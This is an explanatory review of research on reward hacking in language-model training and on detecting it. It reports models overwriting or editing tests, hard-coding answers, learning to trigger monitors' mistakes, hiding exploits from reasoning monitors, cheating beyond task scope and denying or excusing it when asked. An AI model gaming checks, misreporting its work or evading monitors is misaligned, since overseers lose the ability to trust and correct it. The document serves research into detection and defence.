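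| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | warm closing | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | set phrases | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct | set words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

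The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, is the odds that a good answer contains the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so rewarding quality initially discouraged it, and exploiting took over 450 steps to begin. Warm closings were about equally common in good and poor answers, and exploiting began at step 68. Within each set of tasks, a lower ratio always went with a later onset, but this pattern comes from only six runs and doesn't hold perfectly across the two sets. The remaining two runs, with warm closings on VerInstruct and a fixed layout on HealthBench, never showed exploiting.

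On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8, and a model trained without any planted bias scored 47.4 at the end of training. The model that had learned to add set phrases scored 44.4, and the one that had learned to add warm closings scored 43.2. A team comparing these two only with the original would have seen small improvements and could easily have missed that exploiting had prevented most of the possible gain. Only the self-praising model scored below the original, at 36.1.

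General benchmarks were even less informative. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the model that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the original model and 8.5 for the model trained without the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge rewards the same habits as the training did. They didn't test this, but if they're right, a benchmark that uses a model as judge can share the loophole it is supposed to reveal.

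### Training with a monitor

Wong and colleagues added a monitor to the grader and took points away from suspicious attempts. They tested this with Qwen3-4B in the test-overwriting environment, using ten runs per setting. The monitor was either a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, or a larger language model that reads the answer. They counted a run as exploiting if exploits outnumbered correct solutions, or if correct solutions fell below half their original rate.

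Most of the monitored runs still ended up exploiting the loophole. The researchers then closed it and tested the models. Those trained with the language-model monitor performed only slightly better than before training, and far worse than models trained without the loophole. Those trained with the probe performed slightly worse than before training.

The rewards determine how accurate a monitor must be to make exploiting earn less than honest attempts. Suppose the monitor is right 90 percent of the time and takes 3 points from every attempt it flags. An exploit that earns 3.5 points before penalties then averages 3.5 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8 points. If the model can solve 35 percent of the tasks, an honest attempt averages 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3, or 1.25 points. For this model, exploiting earns more once the monitor's accuracy drops below about 83 percent. For a model that solves only 20 percent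 of tasks, the threshold is 90 percent, which is another reason hard tasks encourage exploiting.

A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to whether it will stay above that limit. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made mistakes at random, and even those that were right only 70 percent of the time did at least as well as the real ones. The models could learn to trigger the real monitors' mistakes. In three of the runs, the language-model monitor's accuracy fell by 43 percent during training. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training also fell, by 30 to 34 percent.

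With the loophole closed, models trained under a more capable judge solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent under the standard judge. Heavier penalties also reduced exploiting, but under the harshest setting 40 percent of runs degenerated into returning only wrong answers. In a biography-writing environment, a better judge and a lower flagging threshold stopped the exploiting completely, while an improved probe barely reduced it.

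### Models that left the loophole alone

Models do not always learn to exploit an open loophole. In Countdown-Code, only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained did so, and the other six got better at the arithmetic.

The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models before reinforcement learning, training them to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the test. About 1.2 percent of the solutions, fewer than 200, were exploits, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it was stuck. Several of the models began exploiting within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up exploiting on 96 percent of tasks, and its intended reward collapsed, while Llama-3.1-8B's exploiting rate stayed near zero. In a separate test with 2,000 examples, exploiting began earlier when a higher share of the examples were exploits.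 Removing the exploits before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B kept exploiting near zero throughout and gave the highest intended reward of any condition, about 0.78.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes an environment with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of loophole. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the scores from the flawed and secure graders grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Part of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed, so it overstated the amount of exploiting.

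EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily transfer an exploit from one problem to another. After fine-tuning on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 32B used other kinds in under 5 percent of cases unless asked to, while GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, did so in about 25 percent. But smaller Qwen 3 models exploited loopholes reliably in the studies by Deng and Wong, so the model family can't fully explain the difference. The loopholes also differed a lot. Every prompt named the testing function in the test-overwriting environments that Deng and Wong used. EleutherAI's models often had to work out the exploit from hints disguised as specifications or error messages, so training may have had few exploits to reinforce.

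If so, exploiting probably begins earlier in these experiments than it does with typical loopholes. Researchers studying onset need loopholes that the model finds within a few hundred steps, and will tend to drop the others.

### Gradual or sudden

Earlier work had also asked whether exploiting begins suddenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents in simulations with flawed rewards, including one of traffic joining a highway. The proxy reward was average speed, but the designers wanted short journeys. Above a certain size, the agents learned to hold cars back on the ramp so that traffic on the highway kept moving fast, and the intended reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues called such sudden changes phase transitions. They found them by comparing agents of different sizes, so the results don't show how fast exploiting spreads within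 one training run.

An exploit can spread quickly within a run. In Prime Intellect's experiments, "silver" went from appearing in almost no texts to appearing in half of them in roughly 20 steps. But much of the suddenness comes from plotting the share of attempts, which stays close to zero for much of the time that an exploit's log-odds are rising steadily.

Some exploits spread slowly. The fixed layout in CHERRL took 142 steps to get from the lowest pair of thresholds to the highest, while set phrases on HealthBench took four. Qwen3-4B could produce that layout in only 66 percent of trials when asked to, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features, so it had to learn to produce the layout as well as discover that it raised the reward. A larger bonus did not speed this up.

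Exploiting can also begin, stop and return. The models that Wu and Tang trained tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps, but their own code failed the new tests. From about step 10 they mostly attempted honest solutions, and from about step 25 they went back to rewriting tests, this time successfully. The pattern appeared in all five repeats with each model. A chart of successful exploits would show a sudden start at step 25, but a monitor that also flagged failed attempts could have detected the exploiting at step 1.

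Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found different, earlier signs in a 14-billion-parameter model. Its clean score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while its proxy score climbed to 0.86. Before outright exploits took over, programs that passed the flawed tests but only some of the clean ones became more common. The model's answers to direct questions showed that it had also become better at predicting what the flawed grader would accept.

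Averaging across runs can hide a sudden start. If the exploit rate jumps within 20 steps in each of ten runs, but at different times, the average rises gradually over a much longer period. Smoothing has a similar effect, and Khalifa and colleagues smoothed their published curves. A laboratory usually has only one large run, so the average is a poor guide to how much warning it would get.

The step numbers also don't carry over to large runs. These experiments mostly used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the SimHack recipes typically used 256 attempts per step and a fairly high learning rate. Cutting that rate by a little over half apparently prevented onset within the run. Larger models might find loopholes sooner, or they might solve more of the tasks as intended and have less to gain from exploiting. The effects of task difficulty and contaminated examples seem more likely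 to hold at larger scale, because they depend on which attempts earn reward rather than on the particular settings.

The researchers also knew their loopholes in advance. SimHack can only simulate exploits that someone has already learned to label, and CHERRL's measure of onset depends on knowing which feature to count. A clean grader ran alongside, so the researchers could spot the first exploit as soon as it happened. These experiments therefore measure when exploiting begins, but not the delay before it is detected.

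## Tests of detectors that read code, transcripts and the model's own account

Most training environments have no clean grader running alongside, so a team must look for exploits in the submitted code, the changed files, the transcript of the model's steps, and the model's answer when asked what it did. Researchers have tested detectors that use each of these. The best detectors catch most known exploits, but while exploits are still rare, most of their flags are false alarms.

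### Held-out tests and edited files

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues compared three of the simpler methods on the same programming attempts and checked the flags by hand. They held back 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. An attempt that passes the visible tests but fails a held-out one is suspicious, since hard-coded answers work only for cases the model has seen.

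Fourteen attempts by Codex, Claude Code and Gemini fitted that pattern. Seven were exploits, three were heuristic solutions and four were honest attempts. Of the honest attempts, three were too slow for a large test case and one missed an edge case. Each of these four failed just one held-out test, so the number of failures is a useful clue.

The held-out tests also missed some bad attempts. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test because the test cases were poorly spread. On the nine ambiguous problems, each agent had one exploit that passed every test. On three clear problems, Claude Code hard-coded answers for only a few of the test cases, and at least two of those attempts failed even the visible tests. A failed exploit earns no reward, so training won't reinforce it, but it can still be an early warning, as in the runs by Wu and Tang.

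No hard-coded solution to a clear problem passed the held-out tests. Gabor and colleagues therefore suggest using these tests as a first filter that takes little compute, at least for teams that don't mind missing heuristic solutions.

Checking whether the agent has edited the test files takes even less work, but it found no undeserved scores in this experiment. It flagged six attempts, all by Gemini. In five, Gemini had deleted the test files after passing the tests, apparently because its training had taught it to tidy up. The sixth was the changed testing script mentioned earlier, where the submitted solution was correct. The check also can't find hard-coded answers, because they leave the test files untouched.

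### Judges that read the answer

The third method in *EvilGenie* was a language model that read the problem and the final solution, then labelled the solution as an exploit, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. Codex and Claude Code made 308 attempts, of which 12 were confirmed exploits. With GPT-5 as the judge, the method missed two exploits and raised three false alarms. Both misses were on ambiguous problems where one of the test cases was wrong. The judge had no access to the test cases, so code written to match a wrong answer looked like an honest mistake.

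On the clear problems, GPT-5 and two of the six other judges missed no exploits. This is limited evidence, because the two agents being judged hard-coded answers on only four of those problems. A judge that missed 40 percent of exploits would still catch all four about one time in eight. The reviewers also read only 27 attempts in full, nearly all of which some detector had flagged, and spot-checked others, so they probably counted an exploit as honest if every detector missed it. Gabor and colleagues add that contest problems are probably easier to judge than large codebases, and that a concurrent study found judges much less accurate on SWE-bench.

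HackDetector is the exploit detector for GSO, a benchmark that asks models to make real software run faster. Its judge, GPT-5, has more to compare, because it sees the tests, an expert's solution, the model's solution and a list of criteria. It judges each attempt several times independently, and the majority verdict decides. On average, it flagged about 30 percent of attempts as exploits, and 18 percent of all attempts were flagged but passed the correctness tests. GSO's developers checked hundreds of these flags by hand, but as in *EvilGenie*, this reveals only false alarms, not missed exploits.

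### Judges that read the transcript

A transcript shows whether the agent found its solution in the project's history or worked it out, while the final code doesn't. But a transcript may contain dozens of steps, most of them ordinary.

TRACE is a set of 517 such transcripts from the company Patronus AI. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, had Claude Opus 4.5 write realistic coding sessions, 268 of which contain exploits of 54 kinds. Three software engineers reviewed the sessions and accepted about 81 percent. (A detection method in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) is also called TRACE, but it measures a model's reasoning effort and has nothing to do with this dataset.)

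The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it read one transcript at a time. Deshpande and colleagues call this a detection rate, but it is not the share of exploits caught. It is a macro F1 score, which starts from

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of flags that are right and recall is the share of exploits caught. Macro F1 is the average of this figure for exploits and the same figure for clean transcripts. On this dataset, flipping a coin would score about 50 percent. A judge that raised no false alarms and caught only one exploit in eight would score about 45. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much like that second judge, as all its flags were right but it missed most of the exploits.

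GPT-5.2's score rose to 63 percent when it could compare several transcripts at once. Across the judges, most of the improvement in naming the right kind of exploit came with groups of five, and groups of ten added little. Comparison also worked better when 90 percent of the group was clean than when 25 percent was. This is encouraging for early detection, because exploits are rare at first and GRPO already produces attempts in groups.

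The judges were fairly good at recognising mechanical exploits, such as changed tests. They were much worse at recognising the use of leaked information and the misuse of tools, where the same action can be legitimate in another context. Deshpande and colleagues read 34 transcripts per judge to find out why. Judges often treated the user's acceptance of the work as proof that nothing was wrong. They also treated an agent's openness about its shortcuts as a reason to trust it, and classed worthless code as poor engineering rather than an exploit. The three best judges agreed on 91 percent of transcripts, so a second judge would often repeat the first one's mistake.

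Real exploits are harder to collect than synthetic ones. METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, collected 10,919 transcripts in its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), but only 103 show unprompted reward hacking. METR found these through odd scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, then reviewed each by hand. The dataset probably misses exploits that left an ordinary score and no telltale words.

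METR estimated that its staff could cope with false alarms on about 5 percent of clean transcripts. At that rate, its best monitor caught 87 percent of the exploits. Some of the missed exploits were obvious. In one transcript, an agent interfered with the timing of its own program, but a monitor based on o4-mini rated it 0 out of 10 for suspicion, with the explanation that the agent had not manipulated any timers. METR thinks that better prompts and more capable monitors would fix many of these failures.

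### Why pooled scores flatter a detector

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) converts TRACE, MALT and nine other datasets into one format, with 92,761 entries in all. It tests six language models as judges on 5,021 attempts from only six of the eleven datasets. About half of the attempts in each dataset are exploits.

The main measure is AUROC, called AUC in the pneumonia study. Here it is the chance that a random exploit gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean attempt. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached 0.962 on all attempts combined. It got 93.1 percent of verdicts right and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of clean attempts, which implies it caught about 90 percent of exploits.

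Its results were much worse on the two datasets with multi-turn tool use, MALT and TRACE:

| Judge | Right verdicts, other four datasets | Right verdicts, MALT and TRACE | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% | −15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% | −13.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% | −12.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% | −10.7 |

The share of exploits caught fell even further, by 24.7 to 28.4 points. The published figures imply that Qwen 3.5 Flash caught about 94 percent of exploits in the other datasets but only 70 percent in MALT and TRACE, and that its false alarm rate rose from about 2 to 9.5 percent.

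Pooling hides this drop partly because the easier datasets are larger. Two datasets without any tool use supply nearly three quarters of the attempts, while MALT and TRACE together supply less than a fifth. AUROC makes the imbalance worse because it compares pairs of attempts. Going by dataset sizes, about 70 percent of the pairs match an exploit from one dataset with a clean attempt from another, and only about 2 percent come from within MALT or within TRACE. A detector can therefore raise its score by ranking an obvious exploit in a short answer above a plainly honest attempt at a different kind of task.

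Pooling can be even more misleading when the datasets contain different shares of exploits. If exploits made up 90 percent of one dataset and 10 percent of another, a detector that could only tell which dataset an example came from would have a pooled AUROC of 0.90, much as the hospital alone gave a high AUC in the pneumonia study. Quan and colleagues largely avoided this problem by keeping the share of exploits in each dataset close to half.

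The drop doesn't prove that tool use itself makes exploits harder to spot. MALT and TRACE also differ from the other datasets in length, types of exploit and labelling, and the weakest judge, GPT-5 Nano, got more verdicts right on them. But the results may overstate how well the judges do on long agent sessions, because Quan and colleagues left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, about a quarter of the MALT transcripts they had selected.

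The prompt probably also matters a great deal. GPT-5.2 scored 45 percent on TRACE. By the same measure, Qwen 3.5 Flash would score about 80 percent on MALT and TRACE together. MALT may be easier than TRACE, but Quan and colleagues also gave their judges examples of what to look for, while Deshpande and colleagues withheld their list of exploit types.

Training a specialised detector gave only a modest and uneven improvement on datasets it had not seen. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, holding out each in turn. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one dataset it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. When all six datasets appeared in both training and testing, the trained detector reached 0.997. A detector's score on familiar kinds of exploit is therefore a poor guide to how well it will detect new ones.

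### When only one flag in five is right

Test datasets are about half exploits, but a training run may have very few at first. Suppose that 1 percent of attempts exploit the scoring and that a monitor catches 90 percent of them, with 3.5 percent false alarms. Among 10,000 attempts, 100 are exploits and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 3.5 percent of the 9,900 clean attempts, or about 347. The share of flags that are right is

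90 / (90 + 347) ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. The table repeats the calculation for other exploit rates. The last column uses the error rates implied for Qwen 3.5 Flash on MALT and TRACE, with 70 percent caught and 9.5 percent false alarms.

| Attempts that exploit | Flags per 10,000 attempts | Hours to review, at 5 minutes each | Flags that are right | Flags that are right, MALT and TRACE rates |
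|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 359 | 30 | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 437 | 36 | 21% | 7% |
| 10% | 1,215 | 101 | 74% | 45% |
| 50% | 4,675 | 390 | 96% | 88% |

Reading every flag is impractical in a large run. DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced about 27,000 attempts an hour. If 1 percent of those were exploits, there would be nearly 1,200 flags an hour, and reading them all would take about 98 hours of work for each hour of training.

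METR met the same problem on a smaller scale when it tested GPT-5. According to the figures Gabor and colleagues quote, 18 of 789 attempts were exploits. METR's monitor missed 16.7 percent of them and wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of the clean attempts. It therefore raised 15 correct flags and about 35 false ones, few enough for a small team to read easily.

Exploit rates of a few percent also seem realistic outside laboratories. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public data, agents severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 percent of sessions and severely oversold their work in 1.8 percent. These behaviours aren't the same as reward hacking, but their low base rate affects a monitor in the same way.

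That study used a second model to argue against every flag for severe behaviour. If such a verifier kept 90 percent of the correct flags in the example above and removed 80 percent of the false ones, 81 correct and 69 false flags would remain, so just over half would be correct. This assumes that the verifier doesn't share the first model's blind spots, but the close agreement between judges on TRACE suggests that it often would share them.

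A team that only wants to notice that something is wrong needs to do far less reading, because one confirmed exploit is enough. If a fifth of the flags are right, reading 13 random flags gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one exploit and takes about an hour. Without a monitor, the same chance required reading 300 attempts, which takes 25 hours. Even with the error rates for MALT and TRACE, reading 42 flags would be enough, which takes three and a half hours. The reviewers must also recognise the exploit, and laboratory staff have sometimes dismissed correct flags.

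A team could also watch the number of flags without reading them. In a training step of 512 attempts, this monitor would raise about 18 flags if there were no exploits and 22 if 1 percent of attempts were exploits. Chance moves the count by about four, so nobody would notice the difference in a single step. At 10 percent, the count would be 62. Averaging over many steps would reveal a smaller rise if the false-alarm rate stayed constant while the model changed.

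A monitor with a 90 percent catch rate might catch nine in ten attempts at every exploit, or every attempt at nine kinds of exploit and none at a tenth. If the tenth kind spreads through a training run, the monitor will miss every attempt at it. Accuracy can also fall during training, as in the experiments by Wong, Engels and Nanda, where models learned to trigger their monitor's mistakes.

### Asking the model

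Asking a model whether it cheated takes almost no work. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested this method on cybersecurity tasks in which a model must find a hidden string of letters and numbers. The tasks involve hacking, but each has rules about which systems the model may attack. AISI defined cheating as using a shortcut that broke those rules or went beyond the scope of the task.

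Every model in the study attempted some cheating without being prompted. In one case, a configuration error made a task impossible, and a model's attempts to cheat set off a security alert in AISI's systems. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. An automated monitor counted the attempts, so the true rates may be higher. The study tested finished models, so the rates don't show how often models cheat during training.

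When AISI asked the models about these actions, they didn't consistently acknowledge them, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect a real misunderstanding. Questioning a model can therefore miss an exploit even when the model is sincere, because a model that believes a shortcut is allowed has no reason to report it as cheating. Investigators can use a confession as a lead, but they learn almost nothing from a denial.

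The models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, was not reliable either, and often didn't mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action, because it sets how much it writes at each step. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI still reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results.

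### Whether the reasoning stays readable

Rewarding a model for passing a monitor that reads its chain of thought can train it to hide its exploits, which makes this kind of monitoring less promising than it once looked. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported exploits by an early version of one of the company's reasoning models, and tested judges on both its final answers and its reasoning. They also tried penalising bad reasoning during training. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the model kept exploiting the scoring, but its reasoning looked harmless.

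Recent models pose a further problem because they can do more without writing their reasoning down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what the leading developers had disclosed by mid-October. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and found the model much better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in that reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as still legible and informative, though harder to monitor than before. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Most of these findings come from the developers' own private tests, which differ too much to compare directly.

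AISI's tests of unreleased models suggest the same. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on these results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out the steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

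That change matters because earlier models struggled to evade monitors on tasks they could solve only by writing out their reasoning. As models become able to solve more tasks without writing it out, there are fewer tasks where evasion is hard for this reason.

Some exploits may be no harder to find without readable reasoning. METR found that hiding the reasoning from its monitors made little difference to detecting reward hacking, probably because the exploit was in the code. Only a few of its reward-hacking transcripts had visible reasoning, so the comparison is rough. In *RH-Detect*, removing the reasoning lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950 on a sample of 800 attempts, but raised that of a much smaller judge from 0.779 to 0.849. The extra text may confuse a weak judge more than it helps.

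A changed test file is visible whether or not the model explains it. A missing explanation probably hurts detection more when the actions look ordinary, as when a model recalls a published repair and types it in. Nothing in the code or the commands distinguishes that from solving the problem, so a detector would need either honest reasoning from the model or access to its internal activity.

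## Tests of the finished model: internal signals, impossible tasks and audits

After training, a team may not know which loopholes a high-scoring model encountered. Reading the model's attempts helps only if an exploit is visible in them. Other tests measure how the model reached its answer, or create a situation in which an honest model and an exploiting one would act differently. For most of these tests, the team doesn't need to know the loophole, but several require the original training tasks or a copy of the model from before training.

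### Cutting the reasoning short

Using a loophole is often quicker than solving the task, and *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* turns this into a measurement. The method, truncated reasoning (the TRACE that isn't a dataset), works as follows:

1. The researchers take the model's written reasoning for one attempt and cut it off at various points, for instance after 10, 20 or 30 percent of its length.
2. At each point, the model must answer at once from what remains.
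3. The grader scores these early answers. In the mathematics experiments, the model gave five at each point, and the researchers took the average.
4. They plot the average score against the share of reasoning kept. The area under this curve, between 0 and 1, is the result.

Suppose an honest attempt reaches the right answer only after 80 percent of its reasoning. The curve stays at 0 until then, so the area is about 0.2. A model that copied the answer from a leak in the task might answer correctly after 10 percent, giving an area of about 0.9, even if the rest of its reasoning looked careful.

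The threshold for calling an attempt an exploit is the average area for the same model before reinforcement learning. The original model mostly succeeds on the easier problems, so a trained model that needs even less of its reasoning on harder ones is probably taking a shortcut. A team that kept only the finished model cannot calculate this threshold. If the original model was already exploiting some tasks, the threshold will be too high.

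The researchers tested this on small Qwen2.5 models. In one set of mathematics problems, the prompt contained a "problem ID" that was actually the correct answer, and in another, the grader accepted any negative number. With the leaked ID, truncated reasoning reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 on a model with 3 billion parameters, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. On programming tasks with a leaked solution, truncated reasoning scored 0.6 and the model reading the reasoning scored less than 0.1. Truncated reasoning still scored above 0.8 when only a quarter of the mathematics problems contained the leak, a mix closer to real training data.

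The method also helped with diagnosis. The researchers sorted attempts into two groups by area and asked a language model what distinguished them, and it correctly identified the leaked ID. When they grouped the attempts by a reasoning monitor's verdicts instead, the language model didn't find it. This was a simple planted leak, and real loopholes may be harder to describe even when the attempts are grouped correctly.

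Cutting a model's reasoning short to detect exploits is unreliable when honest answers also come early. This happens with multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess, and with models that keep writing long after they have the answer. It will probably happen more often with newer models. If GPT-6 Astra can solve a 40-minute competition problem without writing out the steps, the test would make many of its honest solutions look like exploits. Comparing the results with the same model's results on problems known to be clean would correct some of this error. The test also requires reasoning to cut, and one small model learned to skip reasoning entirely when it exploited the grader.

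### Gradients and activations

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, use gradients instead. The gradient for a text is the direction in which the model's internal settings would have to change to make that text more probable. The researchers hypothesize that copying an answer and working it out involve different internal computations, so the gradients should differ even when the texts read alike.

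A full gradient contains one number for every setting, which means billions of numbers per attempt. The method, called GRIFT, therefore uses only the five layers of the network that change their input the most. It computes gradients for small add-on components in those layers and compresses them into a short list of numbers, the fingerprint. A standard algorithm then sorts the fingerprints into two groups. Someone reads the 16 attempts nearest the centre of each group and decides which group is exploiting. At five minutes each, that takes less than three hours. (In the experiments, strong language models stood in for the human reader.) Every other attempt gets a score:

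score = e^(−a) / (e^(−a) + e^(−b))

Here a is the squared distance from the attempt's fingerprint to the centre of the exploiting group, and b is the squared distance to the centre of the other group. A score above 0.5 means the attempt is closer to the exploiting group.

On multiple-choice logic questions from an American law school admission test, GRIFT had an F1 of about 80 percent, against 60 percent for truncated reasoning and 40 percent for a model reading the reasoning. On programming tasks, the three scores were about 80, 60 and 10 percent. These figures are hard to interpret without the share of attempts that are exploits. If that share is p, flagging every attempt gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). When half of the attempts are exploits, this is 67 percent, so a detector with an F1 of 60 percent would score worse than flagging every attempt.

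GRIFT works badly once more than 90 percent of attempts are exploits, because its sorting algorithm favours groups of similar size. The same preference would presumably also cause trouble when exploits are very rare. Wang, Pham and colleagues consider the weakness at high exploit rates acceptable, since by then it is late to intervene. But a team testing a finished model may face such a rate. A team that has kept attempts or checkpoints from the middle of the training run could use those instead.

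In the same experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with leaked answers got 67.9 percent of test problems right when they contained the leak, but truly solved only 5.7 percent. The same model trained on clean problems solved 48.4 percent. To repair the damage, the researchers went back to step 10 of training, where the model still solved 30.5 percent, and fine-tuned it on correct answers that GRIFT had classified as honest. This raised the figure to 37.1 percent, while fine-tuning on a random selection of correct answers raised it to 32.0 percent. GRIFT's selection closed a little over a third of the gap between the step-10 model and the one trained on clean problems.

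A monitor can also read activations, the numbers a network computes as it writes. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mixtures of ordinary examples and examples of reward hacking. Their monitor first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites them as a limited set of features. A simple classifier then gave each token a probability of reward hacking, and the monitor averaged these probabilities over tokens and layers to reach a verdict.

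The classifier learned only from models fine-tuned on no exploits and models fine-tuned only on exploits, but it also did well on models fine-tuned on a mixture. When 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were exploits, its F1, measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers, was 0.91 for Falcon, 0.90 for Qwen and 0.76 for Llama. The signal was strongest early in the reasoning in Llama but grew towards the end in Qwen, so a monitor that read only the start would do worse on Qwen.

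The classifier's scores are weaker evidence than they appear. It was trained to tell two fine-tuned copies of a model apart, so it may have partly learned other effects of the fine-tuning data, much as the pneumonia network could identify hospitals. The models also learned their exploits by imitation rather than by reinforcement learning. A team that doesn't know its loophole would have to hope that a classifier trained on example exploits also detects the ones its own model found.

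*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises some evidence from larger models, which Anthropic disclosed about its own. In Claude Opus 4.8, an activation monitor found signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5 percent of sampled training attempts, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, activations differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that were hard to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suppression result is better evidence than a classifier's accuracy because it shows that the model was using the information and that some of its reward depended on it.

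### Tasks with no honest solution

A simpler test is to give the model a task that it cannot pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the instructions. For the Django bug, a changed test might require the software to accept usernames ending in a line break, although according to the bug report, it should reject them. Under the instructions, the model must follow the description and leave the tests unchanged. Every pass therefore counts as an exploit, so no judge has to read the code.

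Each benchmark has two versions. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, the tests expect both the right result and a wrong one, so no ordinary program can satisfy them. A language model wrote the changes to the tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers removed any task that the original repair or the unrepaired code could still pass.

GPT-5, the highest-scoring model they tested, exploited the tests at very different rates in different conditions:

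| Benchmark | Version | Instructions | Impossible tasks passed by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | one-off | strict | 76% |
| SWE-bench | conflicting | strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench | conflicting | looser | 66% |
| SWE-bench | conflicting | strict, with a way to hand the task back | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench | one-off | strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | conflicting | strict | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench | conflicting | looser | 92% |

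LiveCodeBench consists of short contest problems, while SWE-bench involves whole software projects. The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. On ordinary LiveCodeBench tasks, the choice of instructions did not significantly affect performance, so a team looking only at normal scores would not have noticed that the instructions mattered.

Giving the model a way out also cut the exploit rate of OpenAI's o3 from 49 to 12 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Claude models exploited the scoring mostly by editing the tests, so making the test files read-only helped more with them. Hiding the tests brought successful exploits close to zero for every model, but also lowered scores on the normal benchmark.

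It's tempting to use such a rate to correct an ordinary score. Let c be the chance that a model exploits the tests when it cannot solve the task, and suppose that c is the same on ordinary tasks. Then:

pass rate = s + c(1 − s)

s = (pass rate − c) / (1 − c)

With a pass rate of 60 percent, the model truly solves only 13 percent of the tasks if c is 54 percent, but 56 percent if c is 9 percent. Both values of c come from the same model on the same impossible tasks, differing only in whether it could hand the task back. The correction is therefore useless unless c is measured under the same conditions as the score being corrected. Even then, the model may exploit the scoring less often on difficult tasks than on impossible ones.

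A pass in the one-off version is also slightly ambiguous, because in a large project a model might take a single odd test as a clarification of a vague bug report. The conflicting version rules out that interpretation because its tests contradict each other. This difference could partly explain why GPT-5 passed more one-off tasks than conflicting ones.

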